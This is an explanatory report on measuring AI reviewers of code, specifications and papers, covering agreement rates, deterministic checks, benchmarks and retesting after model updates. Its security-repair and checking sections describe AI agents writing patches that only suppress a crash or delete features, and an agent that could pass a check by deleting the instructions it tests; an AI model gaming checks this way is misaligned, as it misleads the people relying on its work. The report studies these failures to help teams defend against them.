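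The best evidence on extra findings comes from reviews of scientific papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' reviewers, and the rest came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which could also read the papers' supplementary files and code.

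About 26% of the AI criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had raised. The scientists judged 81.8% of these correct, compared with 84.4% of the AI criticisms that a human reviewer had also raised, a difference that could be due to chance. The criticisms raised only by AI were somewhat less likely to be highly significant. On these papers, treating all of them as false alarms would have been wrong about four times in five. The study used GPT-5.4 to decide which criticisms matched, after testing it on 164 pairs that people had labelled. The AI reviewers it studied are no longer the newest models.

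The AI reviewers were still wrong more often than the best human reviewers. Depending on the model, 82% to 86% of the AI reviewers' criticisms were correct, compared with 92.3% for the human reviewer whom the scientists rated highest on each paper and 79.1% for the one they rated lowest.

The scientists also commented on what the AI reviewers did badly. Of 260 such comments, 54 were about AI reviewers not knowing what is normal in a field. GPT-5.2, for instance, criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing everything needed to reproduce its analysis, but the CERN collaboration that wrote it normally keeps that material internal. Another 46 were about demands that were too harsh or beyond the paper's scope. In 37, an AI had reported that something was missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 claimed that one paper failed to correct for a known bias in climate models, even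 though the paper described the correction in an equation and several lines of text.

Reviewers of software specifications could easily make the same kinds of mistake. A team may have decided that a service doesn't need encryption on its internal network, and a reviewer who doesn't know about that decision will report the missing encryption as a gap. It is fair to count this as the model's error only if the decision was written down somewhere the model could read it.

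The scientists most often praised the AI reviewers for statistical rigour (45 of 132 comments), followed by reading the submitted code (28). When reviewing one paper, GPT-5.2 compared an equation with the code and found that a reader couldn't tell which of two methods the researchers had used. The scientist who rated this criticism was impressed and admitted that they rarely read code when reviewing because it takes too long. AI reviewers may therefore be most useful for checks that people find tedious.

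### Two people often disagree as well

These overlap figures mean little unless we know how often a second human reviewer would have raised the same points. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* provides this comparison for reviews of papers.

| Share of one human reviewer's criticisms | Another person | One AI reviewer | Three AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also addressed the same part of the paper | 43.8% | 64.2% | 83.0% |
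| Also made the same criticism | 25.8% | 27.1% | 46.3% |

An AI reviewer matched a person's criticisms about as often as another person did, even though it was limited to five criticisms per paper and human reviewers averaged 8.8. It was much more likely than a second person to address the same part of the paper as the first, so a study that compares only locations would overstate how far AI and human reviewers agree. Using several AI reviewers adds less variety than using several people, because the models' criticisms overlap more.

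Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 29.7% of the problems that people had raised in Kumar's pull requests. That would be an ordinary human result if a second person would have raised only about a quarter of the same problems, as with the papers. Kumar's results don't include a second human review, so nobody can tell. The results on instruction files don't include one either, but coverage of 1% to 4% is so low that a second person would probably have done better.

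How well people agree when they judge code directly depends heavily on the question. In *OneCodeReviewBench* (2026), two engineers answered each of 100 code review cases. Their answers matched in 85 cases and differed in seven. The second engineer abstained in the other eight, several times because the language or framework was unfamiliar. These results may overstate agreement between independent engineers, because one of the two was always an author of the benchmark and the engineers may have used AI for help.

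Agreement is much lower when people have to judge whether a review comment is worth making. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), three experts labelled 60 comments as bugs, valid suggestions or noise. Pairs of experts agreed on 48% to 75% of the labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with one of the experts on 72%, close to the highest agreement between two experts.

The lowest agreement comes from the task closest to reviewing specifications. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), five people judged whether an AI's findings about mismatches between a specification and its code were genuine. All five reached a decision on 18 of the findings, and they were unanimous on six of those. Any two of them agreed 61.1% of the time on average, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.13. Some of the disagreement was about which behaviour of an old system the new specification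 should keep, which can't be determined from the files. Three people in the same study had a narrower task, judging whether a test question was relevant, and they agreed 89.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. Both samples are very small.

Human reviewers also disagree with each other, and did so long before AI reviewers existed. In the OpenStack and Qt projects, reviewers can give a proposed change a positive or negative score. Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues (2021) found in *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* that 15% to 37% of the changes with more than one score had received both positive and negative scores. In one Qt review, the reviewers argued for five days about whether a change covered enough and never agreed. Such disagreements help explain why maintainers sometimes reject code that has passed all its tests.

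### How human disagreement limits the score

If people disagree with each other, even a perfect AI reviewer can't agree with all of them. Suppose each finding is either genuine or not, and each person judges it correctly with probability $a$, independently of the others. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

$$A = a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

The 61.1% agreement in the specification study gives an $a$ of about 0.74, so an AI reviewer that was always right would agree with any one of these people only about 74% of the time. An AI reviewer that agreed with one of them 90% of the time would have to share some of that person's mistakes.

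| Agreement between two people | Accuracy of each person | Agreement between a perfect reviewer and one person |
|---|---|---|
| 61.1% | 74% | 74% |
| 75% | 85% | 85% |
| 89.5% | 94% | 94% |

The real limit could be higher or lower, because people's mistakes aren't independent. Two engineers with the same training may share a misconception and so agree more often than their accuracy alone would predict. The calculation also assumes that every finding has a right answer. When reviewers disagree about which behaviour a new system should keep, there may be no right answer until someone with the authority to choose has done so.

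For questions that have an answer, a panel's majority verdict is a better standard than one person's judgment. If five people each judge correctly 74% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 88% of the time. A perfect AI reviewer would agree with that majority 88% of the time, instead of 74% with a single person, which makes it easier to tell a good reviewer from a mediocre one.

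## Which checks should a program make instead of a model?

Reviewers agree most on narrow, exact questions, and a program can often answer those without any reviewer. After repairing a fault that an LLM reviewer reported, the team can either hope that the model catches the next one like it or write a deterministic check for that kind of fault and run it on every later version. The check is usually worth writing if someone can state the rule exactly, a program can extract the parts of the input that the rule compares, and the fault is likely to come back.

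| Finding | Exact rule? | Can a program parse it? | Likely to recur? | Who should check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `repair.md` reads a field that no file writes | Yes | Yes, if field lists have a fixed layout | Yes | A program |
| Two files state different version numbers | Yes | Yes | Yes | A program |
| "Highest" could mean the largest number or the most urgent | No | No | Yes | A model, until each file states the direction in its own field |
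| A one-off data import left a typing error | Yes | Yes | No | Nobody, once someone has corrected it |
| Skipping unranked records is a bad policy | No | No | Perhaps | A person |

Suppose a check takes two hours to write and test, and a person spends 15 minutes on each report of the fault. The check then makes up for the time spent on it after eight reports. If the fault does damage that nobody notices, the check may be worth writing after one report, because the model can miss the fault. In AEGIS, the only defects that Calboreanu rated as high severity were the five mismatches between what one agent writes and what another expects.

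A rule can be exact and still be wrong. Parris's scanner flagged code that swallows errors, including code that programmers had written that way on purpose. A check that raises many such false alarms takes up as much of people's time as a bad reviewer.

### From a finding to a check

To make the field names in `triage.md` and `repair.md` easy to parse, the team first has to write its field lists in a fixed layout:

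```
triage.md                    repair.md
  writes queue.json            reads queue.json
    ticket_id                    ticket_id
    priority_score               fix_priority
```

The check then takes a few lines:

```
written  = empty set
problems = empty list

for each specification file:
    for each field listed under "writes <data file>":
        add (data file, field) to written

for each specification file:
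    for each field listed under "reads <data file>":
        if (data file, field) is not in written:
            add "reads <field>, which no file writes" to problems
    for each other word that contains an underscore:
        if the file does not list that word as a field:
            add "mentions <word>, which is not a listed field" to problems

if written is empty:
    add "found no field lists" to problems

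fail if problems is not empty
```

The check is a program too, so it can have bugs. It needs its own examples, each with the correct result, and the team should run them whenever somebody edits the check.

| Example | Right result |
|---|---|
| `triage.md` writes `priority_score`, and `repair.md` uses `fix_priority` throughout | Fail |
| Both files use `priority_score` throughout | Pass |
| `repair.md` lists `priority_score`, but its instructions still mention `fix_priority` | Fail |
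| `triage.md` also writes `reporter_name`, which no file reads | Pass |
| Someone has changed the layout, and the program finds no lists | Fail |

The third example shows why the underscore rule is needed. The original `repair.md` mentions `fix_priority` three times, in the field list, the instruction on what to repair first and the instruction on what to skip. If a developer corrected only the list, a check that compares lists would pass, and the agent would still skip every record. The last example guards against a check that passes everything because it found nothing to compare.

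The underscore rule will also raise false alarms, such as on the names of system settings, so the team will need a list of exceptions. The team should add each new false alarm to the examples that the rule must let through.

A model can write the check, but a person should choose the examples, because checks written by models can also reject correct work, as those in *VerifierBench* did.

### Sorting the AEGIS defects

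Calboreanu sorted the 51 AEGIS defects into seven categories. The last two columns of this table are our own judgement, not Calboreanu's.

| Category | Defects | What a program could do | Who should check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated references to Jira, the ticket system | 12 | Search for a list of retired names | Mostly a program |
| Version drift | 9 | Compare version numbers across files | A program |
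| No mention of the newest of the seven agents | 7 | Compare each list of agents with the full list | A program |
| Label and contract gaps | 6 | Compare each label with the approved list | Mostly a program |
| Schema mismatches between files | 5 | Compare the fields written with the fields read | A program |
| Misleading text | 8 | Little | A model or a person |
| Formula and timing drift | 4 | Compare numbers that have a fixed place in each file | A program for some |

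The first five categories contain 39 of the 51 defects, or 76%. This is a rough figure because the specification files aren't public and nobody has run such scripts on them. A simple script would probably miss some of the 39. In one label defect, a checklist step was to confirm that a setting was on if another agent was in a reduced mode, but that agent's file had the setting off. A script would have to interpret the condition to detect the conflict. But one of the "formula and timing" defects was a change history entry that mentioned a deleted file, and a script can easily check whether a file exists.

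Calboreanu ran text searches to confirm each repair, and calls them "necessary but not sufficient" because they missed what the study describes as semantic inconsistencies in rounds 6 to 8. However, three of the six defects in those rounds were schema defects, including the mismatch between `priority_score` and `fix_priority`. A search for an old name can confirm that the name is gone, but it can't reveal that two current names differ unless someone thinks to compare them. A script that compared every field would have caught that mismatch in the first round, but it wouldn't have caught a paragraph that misdescribes the system in words that appear nowhere else.

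### A fixed procedure around a model

A program can also control how a model reviews, even if it makes no findings itself. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) describes a tool of that name, which Alibaba publishes as open source. It splits the work as follows:

| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Choose which changed files to review | A program, using file names and types |
| Choose a checklist for each file | A program, using the project's rules |
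| Limit what the model can look up | A program, which allows 500 lines per reading and 100 matches per search |
| Look for faults | A model, with a separate instance for each file |
| Attach each comment to a line | A program, or a model if the quoted code matches nothing |
| Delete comments that the change itself contradicts | A model that sees only the change and the comments |

The model in the last step can delete comments but can't add any. It must keep any comment that depends on other files, because it doesn't have access to those files.

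The developers tested the tool on 200 real pull requests with 1,505 expert-verified comments. They compared it with the standard review commands of Claude Code and Codex, running on the same models. The table shows three of the six models.

| Model and tool | Comments | Precision | Recall | F1 | Tokens per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, OpenCodeReview | 889 | 33.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 385,000 |
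| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 5,980 | 7.2% | 28.9% | 11.6% | 5,664,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, OpenCodeReview | 465 | 37.8% | 11.7% | 17.9% | 352,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 1,200 | 15.9% | 12.7% | 14.1% | 2,062,000 |
| GPT-5.5, OpenCodeReview | 728 | 32.1% | 15.5% | 21.0% | 422,000 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 266 | 27.8% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 525,000 |

OpenCodeReview had a higher F1 with all six models and used between a fifth and a fifteenth of Claude Code's tokens. But Claude Code found more of the experts' problems with every model that ran on both. With Claude Opus 4.6, it found 134 more problems and made 5,091 more comments, or 38 for each extra problem. If each comment takes 15 minutes to check, that's more than nine hours per extra problem, so most teams would prefer OpenCodeReview's shorter list. Compared with Codex, OpenCodeReview found three times as many problems, with only slightly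 better precision.

These precision figures are probably too low for all the tools, because a useful comment counted as false if no expert had made it. A model also decided which comments matched the experts'.

*OpenCodeReview* credits the deletion step for the high precision, but it reports no test without that step, so the shorter list of findings may have come from the checklists or the limits on searching. It also doesn't measure how much the findings vary between runs, although it presents unstable results as one of the two main problems the tool addresses. The program guarantees that the same file gets the same checklist every time, but not that the model applies every item on it.

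The tool's fixed steps also have a drawback, because they skip test data, generated code, and any file whose changes would fill more than 80% of the model's context window (the most text it can take in at once). A team that treats "no findings" as approval should know which files the tool skipped.

### Running the reviewer's own fix

Programs can also check a model's findings after the review. Jin and Chen built a filter to catch the kind of false rejections they had measured. When the reviewer rejects a function and proposes a fix, the filter runs the original and the fixed version on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description.

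| Original code | Proposed fix | What the filter concludes | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | The fix was unnecessary | Pass |
| Passes | Fails | The fix broke working code | Pass |
| Fails | Passes | The fix repaired a real fault | Fail |
| Fails | Fails | The extra tests or the fix may be wrong | Return to the benchmark's tests and ask again, up to twice; if that settles nothing, fail |

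Suppose the reviewer that rejected the largest-number function for not handling an empty list also adds a line to handle one. Both versions give the same answer for every list that contains a number, so the filter changes the verdict to a pass unless GPT-4o's extra tests include an empty list. In that case, the original fails, the fix passes and the mistaken rejection stands.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the newest of the five reviewers. With the fullest prompt, its error rates changed as follows:

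| Collection | Correct functions rejected, before and after | Faulty functions passed, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 46.0% → 8.7% | 1.9% → 3.1% |
| MBPP | 61.2% → 27.2% | 5.3% → 5.6% |
| QuixBugs | 50.0% → 22.5% | 5.0% → 7.5% |

On MBPP, if one function in ten were faulty, the filter would remove about 306 false rejections per 1,000 functions and let through less than one extra fault. False rejections fell for all five models on all three collections.

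This evaluation makes the filter look better than it is, though, because the correct functions are the benchmark's published solutions, which should pass the benchmark's own tests. Running those tests without the reviewer would have rejected almost none of the correct functions, while the filter still rejected 27.2% of them on MBPP.

The filter is more likely to overrule a correct rejection when the tests are weaker. If a reviewer rejected one of Dong's faulty functions for the right reason, the visible tests would not expose the fault, so the filter would overrule the rejection unless one of the extra tests did. Jin and Chen's results on QuixBugs, where the tests are often shallow, are consistent with this. Four of the five models passed more faulty functions with the filter, although the increase was only 2.5 percentage points for each.

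A cautious team could therefore use the filter to sort rejections instead of overruling them. Developers would first review the rejections that come with a test that the original code fails and the fix passes, then the rest.

### Specifications that a program can run

Jin and Chen's filter needs tests that express what the code should do. Zietsman argues that teams should write those tests before they use any AI review. The model that writes the code and the model that reviews it can share misconceptions, so Zietsman considers AI review circular unless it has an outside reference. An executable specification provides that reference because its results don't depend on any model's knowledge.

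Zietsman's specifications consist of scenarios that state a situation, an event and the required result. One for the bug pipeline might read:

```
Given ticket A with priority_score 1
  And ticket B with priority_score 4
When the repair agent chooses its next record
Then it chooses ticket A
```

The scenario would settle what "highest" means. It would also keep checking the code after the review. If an agent later tidied the code and removed a condition that looked unnecessary, the scenario would fail, whatever the agent intended.

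In Zietsman's three experiments, scenarios caught all 15 planted bugs, including the diagnosis-rule bug that every model missed in every run. This result was almost guaranteed, because Zietsman wrote each scenario for a known bug. The experiments show that a program can enforce a rule that every model misses, but they don't measure how often a team would think to write such a rule down.

Zietsman also lists the defects that executable specifications don't catch, with the best remedy for each:

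| Defect | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has written the scenario yet | The last page of a list is exactly full | Write it |
| There are too many combinations to write out | Dozens of settings that affect one another | Tests that generate many inputs and check a general rule |
| The fault appears only in a running system | Two processes change the same record at once | Monitoring and load tests |
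| The structure of the code is poor | Half the modules use an old design and half a new one | Rules about which parts may depend on which, then AI review |
| The specification is wrong | The software does what the document requires but not what users need | Tests with users |

In this scheme, AI review is mainly for structural problems that nobody has turned into a rule. Zietsman concedes that this category has the least evidence, and other evidence doesn't support such a narrow role. Claude caught the textbook bugs in Zietsman's own study without a specification, and GPT-5.6 Terra caught some of the faulty functions that had passed Dong's visible tests. Teams will always leave some scenarios unwritten, and an AI reviewer can find some of them.

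Another objection to writing specifications first is that it takes too long. Zietsman responds by citing a study at BMW, where a model drafted scenarios in under five minutes and staff reported saving up to a day per feature. But if the same model writes both the scenarios and the code, both can contain the same misconception, so a person who knows the field has to check the scenarios.

The bug pipeline's scenario is also harder to test because `repair.md` is a set of instructions to a model rather than code. Running the scenario means running the repair agent, which might choose ticket A nine times and ticket B the tenth. The team would have to run the scenario repeatedly and decide how many failures to accept.

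### Work that passes its tests

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied how much a passing test suite misses (METR, 2026). It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI agents fix real problems in open-source projects and a program runs tests on the result. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 AI contributions, 265 of which had passed the tests, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

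The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the contributions that passed, even after METR adjusted for their strictness. METR measured that strictness by showing them 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted years before, of which they approved only 68%. It then divided every approval rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% would become 50%.

The adjustment is uncertain, and METR's error margins don't include that uncertainty. With only 47 human solutions, the true approval rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted score in this example between 43% and 63%. But the maintainers objected to more than minor details. Even when METR counted a contribution as a success if it was at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, the scores were only about half of those based on the tests.

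Some rejections concerned style or the project's conventions, and a linter could have caught part of that. Others were for more serious faults that the tests had missed, where the contribution didn't solve the problem or broke other code. The tests rarely failed good work. Maintainers looked at 31 contributions that had failed, covering 27 problems, and found a valid solution to only one problem. Tests like these mostly err by passing bad work, while LLM reviewers of short code mostly err by rejecting good work, which is a reason to use both.

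The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would get comments and try again. METR doesn't claim to have found a limit on what models can do.

Security repairs show the same problem with newer models. A common test is to rerun the input that caused the crash and see whether the program still crashes. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026), a Northwestern University study, compared this test with the tests each project's maintainers wrote for the real repair, using 112 bugs from 84 projects. According to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, the newest Claude model tested stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the maintainers' tests only about 61% of the time. About a third of Claude Opus 4.7's crash-stopping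 patches failed those tests.

In one example, the maintainers of the programming language PHP fixed a crash by correcting the faulty logic. An alternative patch in the style of an AI agent raised an error whenever the inputs looked unusual, which stopped the crash but also blocked calls that PHP is supposed to handle. Both patches passed PHP's existing tests, and only the maintainers' new test distinguished them.

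The researchers call a patch that stops the crash but breaks the feature "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it hides the flaw and gives false assurance. That is a little overstated, since blocking a known attack can give developers time to write a proper fix. But people are less likely to look at the flaw again once the ticket is closed.

*PatchBench* (2026) found similar failures in more recent models. It tested patches on the original crash, related attacks and harmless inputs. GPT-5.6 Sol produced 81 patches that stopped the original crash but failed the wider tests, and 41 of them only guarded against the symptom. Claude Opus 4.8 produced 87 such patches, of which 47 only guarded against the symptom. Other patches deleted the operation that crashed, or the whole feature.

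METR's results show that people notice problems that tests miss, but in the two security studies, a better set of tests exposed the bad patches. The crash test gave consistent results but checked the wrong thing. Tests can also reject good work. In the Northwestern study, one agent wrote a correct repair, but the benchmark counted it as a failure because a test the agent had also written clashed with the maintainers' test file.

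Letting an agent run the checks while it works can help a lot. In the Northwestern study, telling agents how to build and test the code raised their success rate on C and C++ bugs by 20 percentage points. But an agent that can see a check can also satisfy it without solving the problem. If the repair agent's author model had to make the field name check pass, it could delete `fix_priority` from `repair.md` along with both instructions that mention it. The check would pass, but the repair agent would no longer have an order of priority. A team can guard against this by hiding some tests from the author model and having a reviewer look closely at any change that makes a failing check pass by removing something.

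## How can a team measure the reliability of its own AI reviewer?

Published error rates depend so heavily on the model, the prompt and the material that a team can't assume any of them apply to its own reviewer. The team can measure its reviewer's error rates using faults it has already found and fixed. These faults come from the team's own kind of work and are harder for reviewers to catch than planted ones.

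### Building the test

For each past fault, the team saves the version just before the fix and the version just after it. Fixes often include unrelated changes, so the team should trim each pair until the fault is the only difference. For the bug pipeline, the faulty version would be the original two files, and the corrected version would use `priority_score` throughout. Recent faults are better than old ones because a model's training data may include old public code and its repair.

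Next, the team checks that both labels are right. For code, the faulty version should fail a test that the corrected version passes. For a specification, someone who knows the system has to read both versions. Wrong labels can produce a convincing but false pattern. Before Mahmud removed six mislabelled pairs from the hardware benchmark, most models seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the faults written by one code generator. All of those misses came from three modules whose logic was correct. All twelve reviewers had also passed another of the six mislabelled modules, so a label that every reviewer contradicts is worth rechecking.

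The method of comparing outputs matters too. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) tested models that converted code from Python 2 to Python 3. Python treats 2 and 2.0 as equal, so an ordinary comparison won't detect that a function returns a different type of number after the conversion. The study used a stricter comparison and found that this choice materially affected the measured error rate.

The team then removes anything that gives the answer away, such as a file name, commit message or comment. Mahmud discarded two candidate pairs because a comment marked the correct line. The reviewer should also see only one version at a time, because choosing between two versions is easier than judging one. Gemini 3.8 Flash judged both versions correctly in 87% of Mahmud's pairs when it saw them separately, but picked the correct one in 97% when it saw them side by side.

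The reviewer should run exactly as it does in daily use, with the same prompt, tools, settings and filters. CodeRabbit's *Claude Opus 5 review* (2026) scored only the comments that remained after the company's usual verification and filtering, and ran each configuration three times. The program that extracts verdicts from the reviewer's answers is also part of the setup. Claude Sonnet 4.6 strictly followed Mahmud's requested format in only a third of its answers. Mahmud's program could still extract a verdict from all of them, but a program that accepted only the exact format would have rejected the other two thirds and made the same reviewer look far worse.

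The reviewer's verdicts on the pairs give its false acceptance and false rejection rates. For each faulty version it rejected, someone also decides whether the reviewer's reason names the known fault, describes a fault that doesn't exist, or is too vague to tell. A model can do a first pass, preferably one from a different family than the reviewer, because both models that judged explanations in Mahmud's study favoured their own family, by up to 9 percentage points.

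The team should also record which faults its deterministic checks already report. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) shows why, using scripted stand-ins for an AI agent that checks a bank's credit-scoring model. One stand-in only repeated what the checks had reported. It scored three out of five for faults found but found neither of the two faults that the checks had missed.

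### How many faults are enough?

A reviewer that catches every fault in the test can still have a miss rate above zero. If it misses each fault with probability $p$, its chance of catching all $n$ is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

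| Faults in the test, all caught | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Most teams will struggle to collect 300 past faults, so they can't show that a reviewer misses fewer than 1% of faults. Thirty pairs can still reveal that a reviewer rejects half of all correct work.

If the reviewer misses some faults, the team needs a two-sided confidence interval for its miss rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 3 of Mahmud's 114 faulty modules (2.6%), with an exact 95% interval of 0.5% to 7.5%. Among 1,000 similar faults, it might therefore miss as few as 5 or as many as 75.

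These calculations assume that the faults are independent. Running the reviewer 30 times on each of ten faults still gives a sample of ten faults, not 300, because the repeats show how consistent the reviewer is on those ten and reveal little about any others. Several variants of the same fault aren't independent either.

To compare two reviewers, the team should run both on the same artefacts and count the ones where only one reviewer was right. Suppose only the new reviewer is right on eight artefacts, and only the old one is right on two. If the reviewers were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time, just as it would between heads and tails in ten coin tosses. A split at least as uneven as nine to one would occur about 2% of the time. This calculation is called McNemar's exact test.

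### Findings that match no known fault

An open-ended review may also report real faults that aren't on the team's list. To avoid counting these as false alarms, the team can have a person check a random sample of the unmatched findings. In this invented example, the team merges duplicates and is left with 400 findings, of which 60 match known faults and 340 don't. A person checks a random 50 of the 340 and confirms that 15 are real faults.

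| | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unmatched findings that are real | 15/50 = 30% | 19% to 44% |
| Real faults among the 340 | 102 | 65 to 149 |
| Precision over all 400 findings | (60 + 102)/400 ≈ 41% | 31% to 52% |

If the team had counted every unmatched finding as false, precision would have been 15%. Checking the sample at 15 minutes per finding takes about 12.5 hours, compared with 85 hours for all 340 findings.

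The sample has to be random, because the first or most severe findings may be better than the rest. The person checking shouldn't know which reviewer made a finding, and a second person should check some of the same findings, since people often disagree about what counts as a fault. If they confirm a fault in a version the team had labelled correct, the team needs to change the label and rescore the verdict. This sampling corrects precision but not recall, because the list still lacks faults that neither the team nor the reviewer has noticed. Estimates of their number based on the overlap between repeated runs can be much too low.

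### Testing the test

A program that runs and scores this test can be faulty. Three successive versions of Ahmadi Achachlouei's test program passed every automatic check but contained serious defects.

| Version | Checks passed | Defects that the checks missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15 of 15 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 41 of 41 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 62 of 62 | 1 |

In one defect, the program meant to compare two implementations never ran the one under test, so every comparison passed. In another, the miss rate excluded missing or invalid answers instead of counting them as misses. If an agent found one of two faults and returned an unreadable answer for the other, its miss rate would have been 0% instead of 50%. The author found these defects through design reviews, with help from AI.

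Ahmadi Achachlouei then made 16 mutants of the test program, each a copy with one of the old defects put back, to test whether the checks would catch them. The current suite rejects all 16, but three survived until the author added checks aimed specifically at them. The perfect score therefore shows that the suite would catch these defects if they returned, but not how many new defects it would catch.

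The suite also searched the test material for forbidden words that might reveal the answer. Three hints that used none of those words, including a change history that mentioned a "superseded parameter table", passed all 64 checks. A word list can catch only wording that somebody thought of. If a team banned the words "bug" and "wrong" from its own test, a note that `fix_priority` is "the former name" would still reveal the mismatch. Someone who didn't build the test should check the material for such hints.

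A team can also check the test itself with little effort by running it on fake reviewers whose scores the team already knows. A reviewer that passes everything should get a false acceptance rate of 100% and a false rejection rate of 0%, and one that fails everything should get the reverse. Ahmadi Achachlouei similarly used scripted stand-ins. Four of them had different flaws, but all four scored four out of six on simple accuracy. The study didn't test any real AI agent, so it provides evidence about how tests fail but not about how well agents perform.

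### When to repeat the test

| What changed | What to test |
|---|---|
| The reviewer's model, prompt, tools or settings | The saved pairs |
| The type of artefact | New pairs of that type |
| The model that writes the work | A fresh sample of its work, with labels that someone has checked |
| Nothing that the team knows of | A small set of saved pairs, at regular intervals |

A newer model can make a reviewer stricter, more lenient or less able to tell good work from bad. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 score the same 220 research proposals with the same prompt. GPT-5.5 was stricter, and with a pass mark of 6, the two models would have disagreed on 33% of the proposals. Some of that disagreement is ordinary variation between runs. When Zhang and Yang selected the top 30% of proposals, two runs of GPT-5.5 differed on 18% of the selection, while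 GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 differed on 27%.

It is hard to predict whether a model update will make a reviewer harsher or more lenient. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, the update from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 shifted severity by 45 points, and the update from 4.5 to 4.6 shifted it by 133 points in the opposite direction.

The effect of an update can also depend on what the model is reviewing. After an update from version 3.1 to 3.2, Mistral Small gave 93% of Zhang and Yang's research proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific explanation for each. On 48 short Python functions, half with a planted bug, the new version told good from bad almost as well as the old one, but its average score rose from 5.0 to 6.8. A team with a pass mark of 6 would have found its reviewer much more lenient. Qwen's update made it more lenient on proposals but had no detectable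 effect on its reviews of code.

Evidence from commercial code review is weaker because the vendors run the tests themselves. In CodeRabbit's *What Claude Opus 4.7 means for AI code review*, adding that model raised the number of known issues caught from 55 to 68 out of 100. In a later CodeRabbit test, Opus 5 at its "x-high" effort setting caught 55.2% of about 100 known issues, compared with 61.1% for the models CodeRabbit was already using. Its main comments were slightly more precise (39.3% against 35.2%). Differences this small could be due to chance, but they give no reason to assume that an upgrade will help. CodeRabbit also warns that telling the reviewer to report only severe issues may suppress useful findings, so prompt changes need testing too.

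A reviewer's error rates can change when the coding agent changes, even if the reviewer stays the same. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) gave unchanged reviewers patches that 35 configurations of a coding agent had written for the same 250 software issues. GPT-6 Sol approved between 2% and 69% of the patches that had failed their tests, depending on the configuration, and it tended to approve more of the failures from more capable configurations. This is a correlation, and the tests are imperfect, but Li found the same pattern with a second agent tool. A team that changes its coding model can't detect this problem by rerunning the saved pairs, because they contain none of the new model's work.

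Correcting for the reviewer's old error rates is a tempting shortcut. In principle, a team can estimate the share of work that is really correct from the share that the reviewer passes:

$$\text{share correct} = \frac{\text{share passed} - \text{FA}}{1 - \text{FA} - \text{FR}}$$

Suppose FA was 40% and FR was 22% for the old author model. These are GPT-6 Sol's median rates in Li's study. If the reviewer passes 70% of the new model's work, the formula gives 0.30/0.38, or 79%. But if FA has risen to 50% for the new model, the right answer is 0.20/0.28, or 71%. The small denominator magnifies any error in the old rates. When Li used this correction to compare successive versions of agents, the average error rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. It's safer to check a sample of the new work directly.

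Hosted reviewers can also change without the team doing anything. Anthropic uses developers' reactions to review comments to tune its code reviewer, and it has changed the default reasoning effort in Claude Code. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), the code Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for one task passed every test one day, but the code it wrote for the same task the next day failed one. The paper suggests an unannounced change as the cause, though random variation could explain a single case.

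A routine retest can be fairly small. Zhang and Yang found that about 24 items, including both sound and flawed ones, were usually enough to diagnose a reviewer that still worked, and they recommend scoring each item several times. But a small set can understate a change. On their 48 test items, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 disagreed on 12.5% of the pass-or-fail decisions, compared with 33% on the larger set. If a small retest gives a borderline result, the team should run the full test before relying on the reviewer again.
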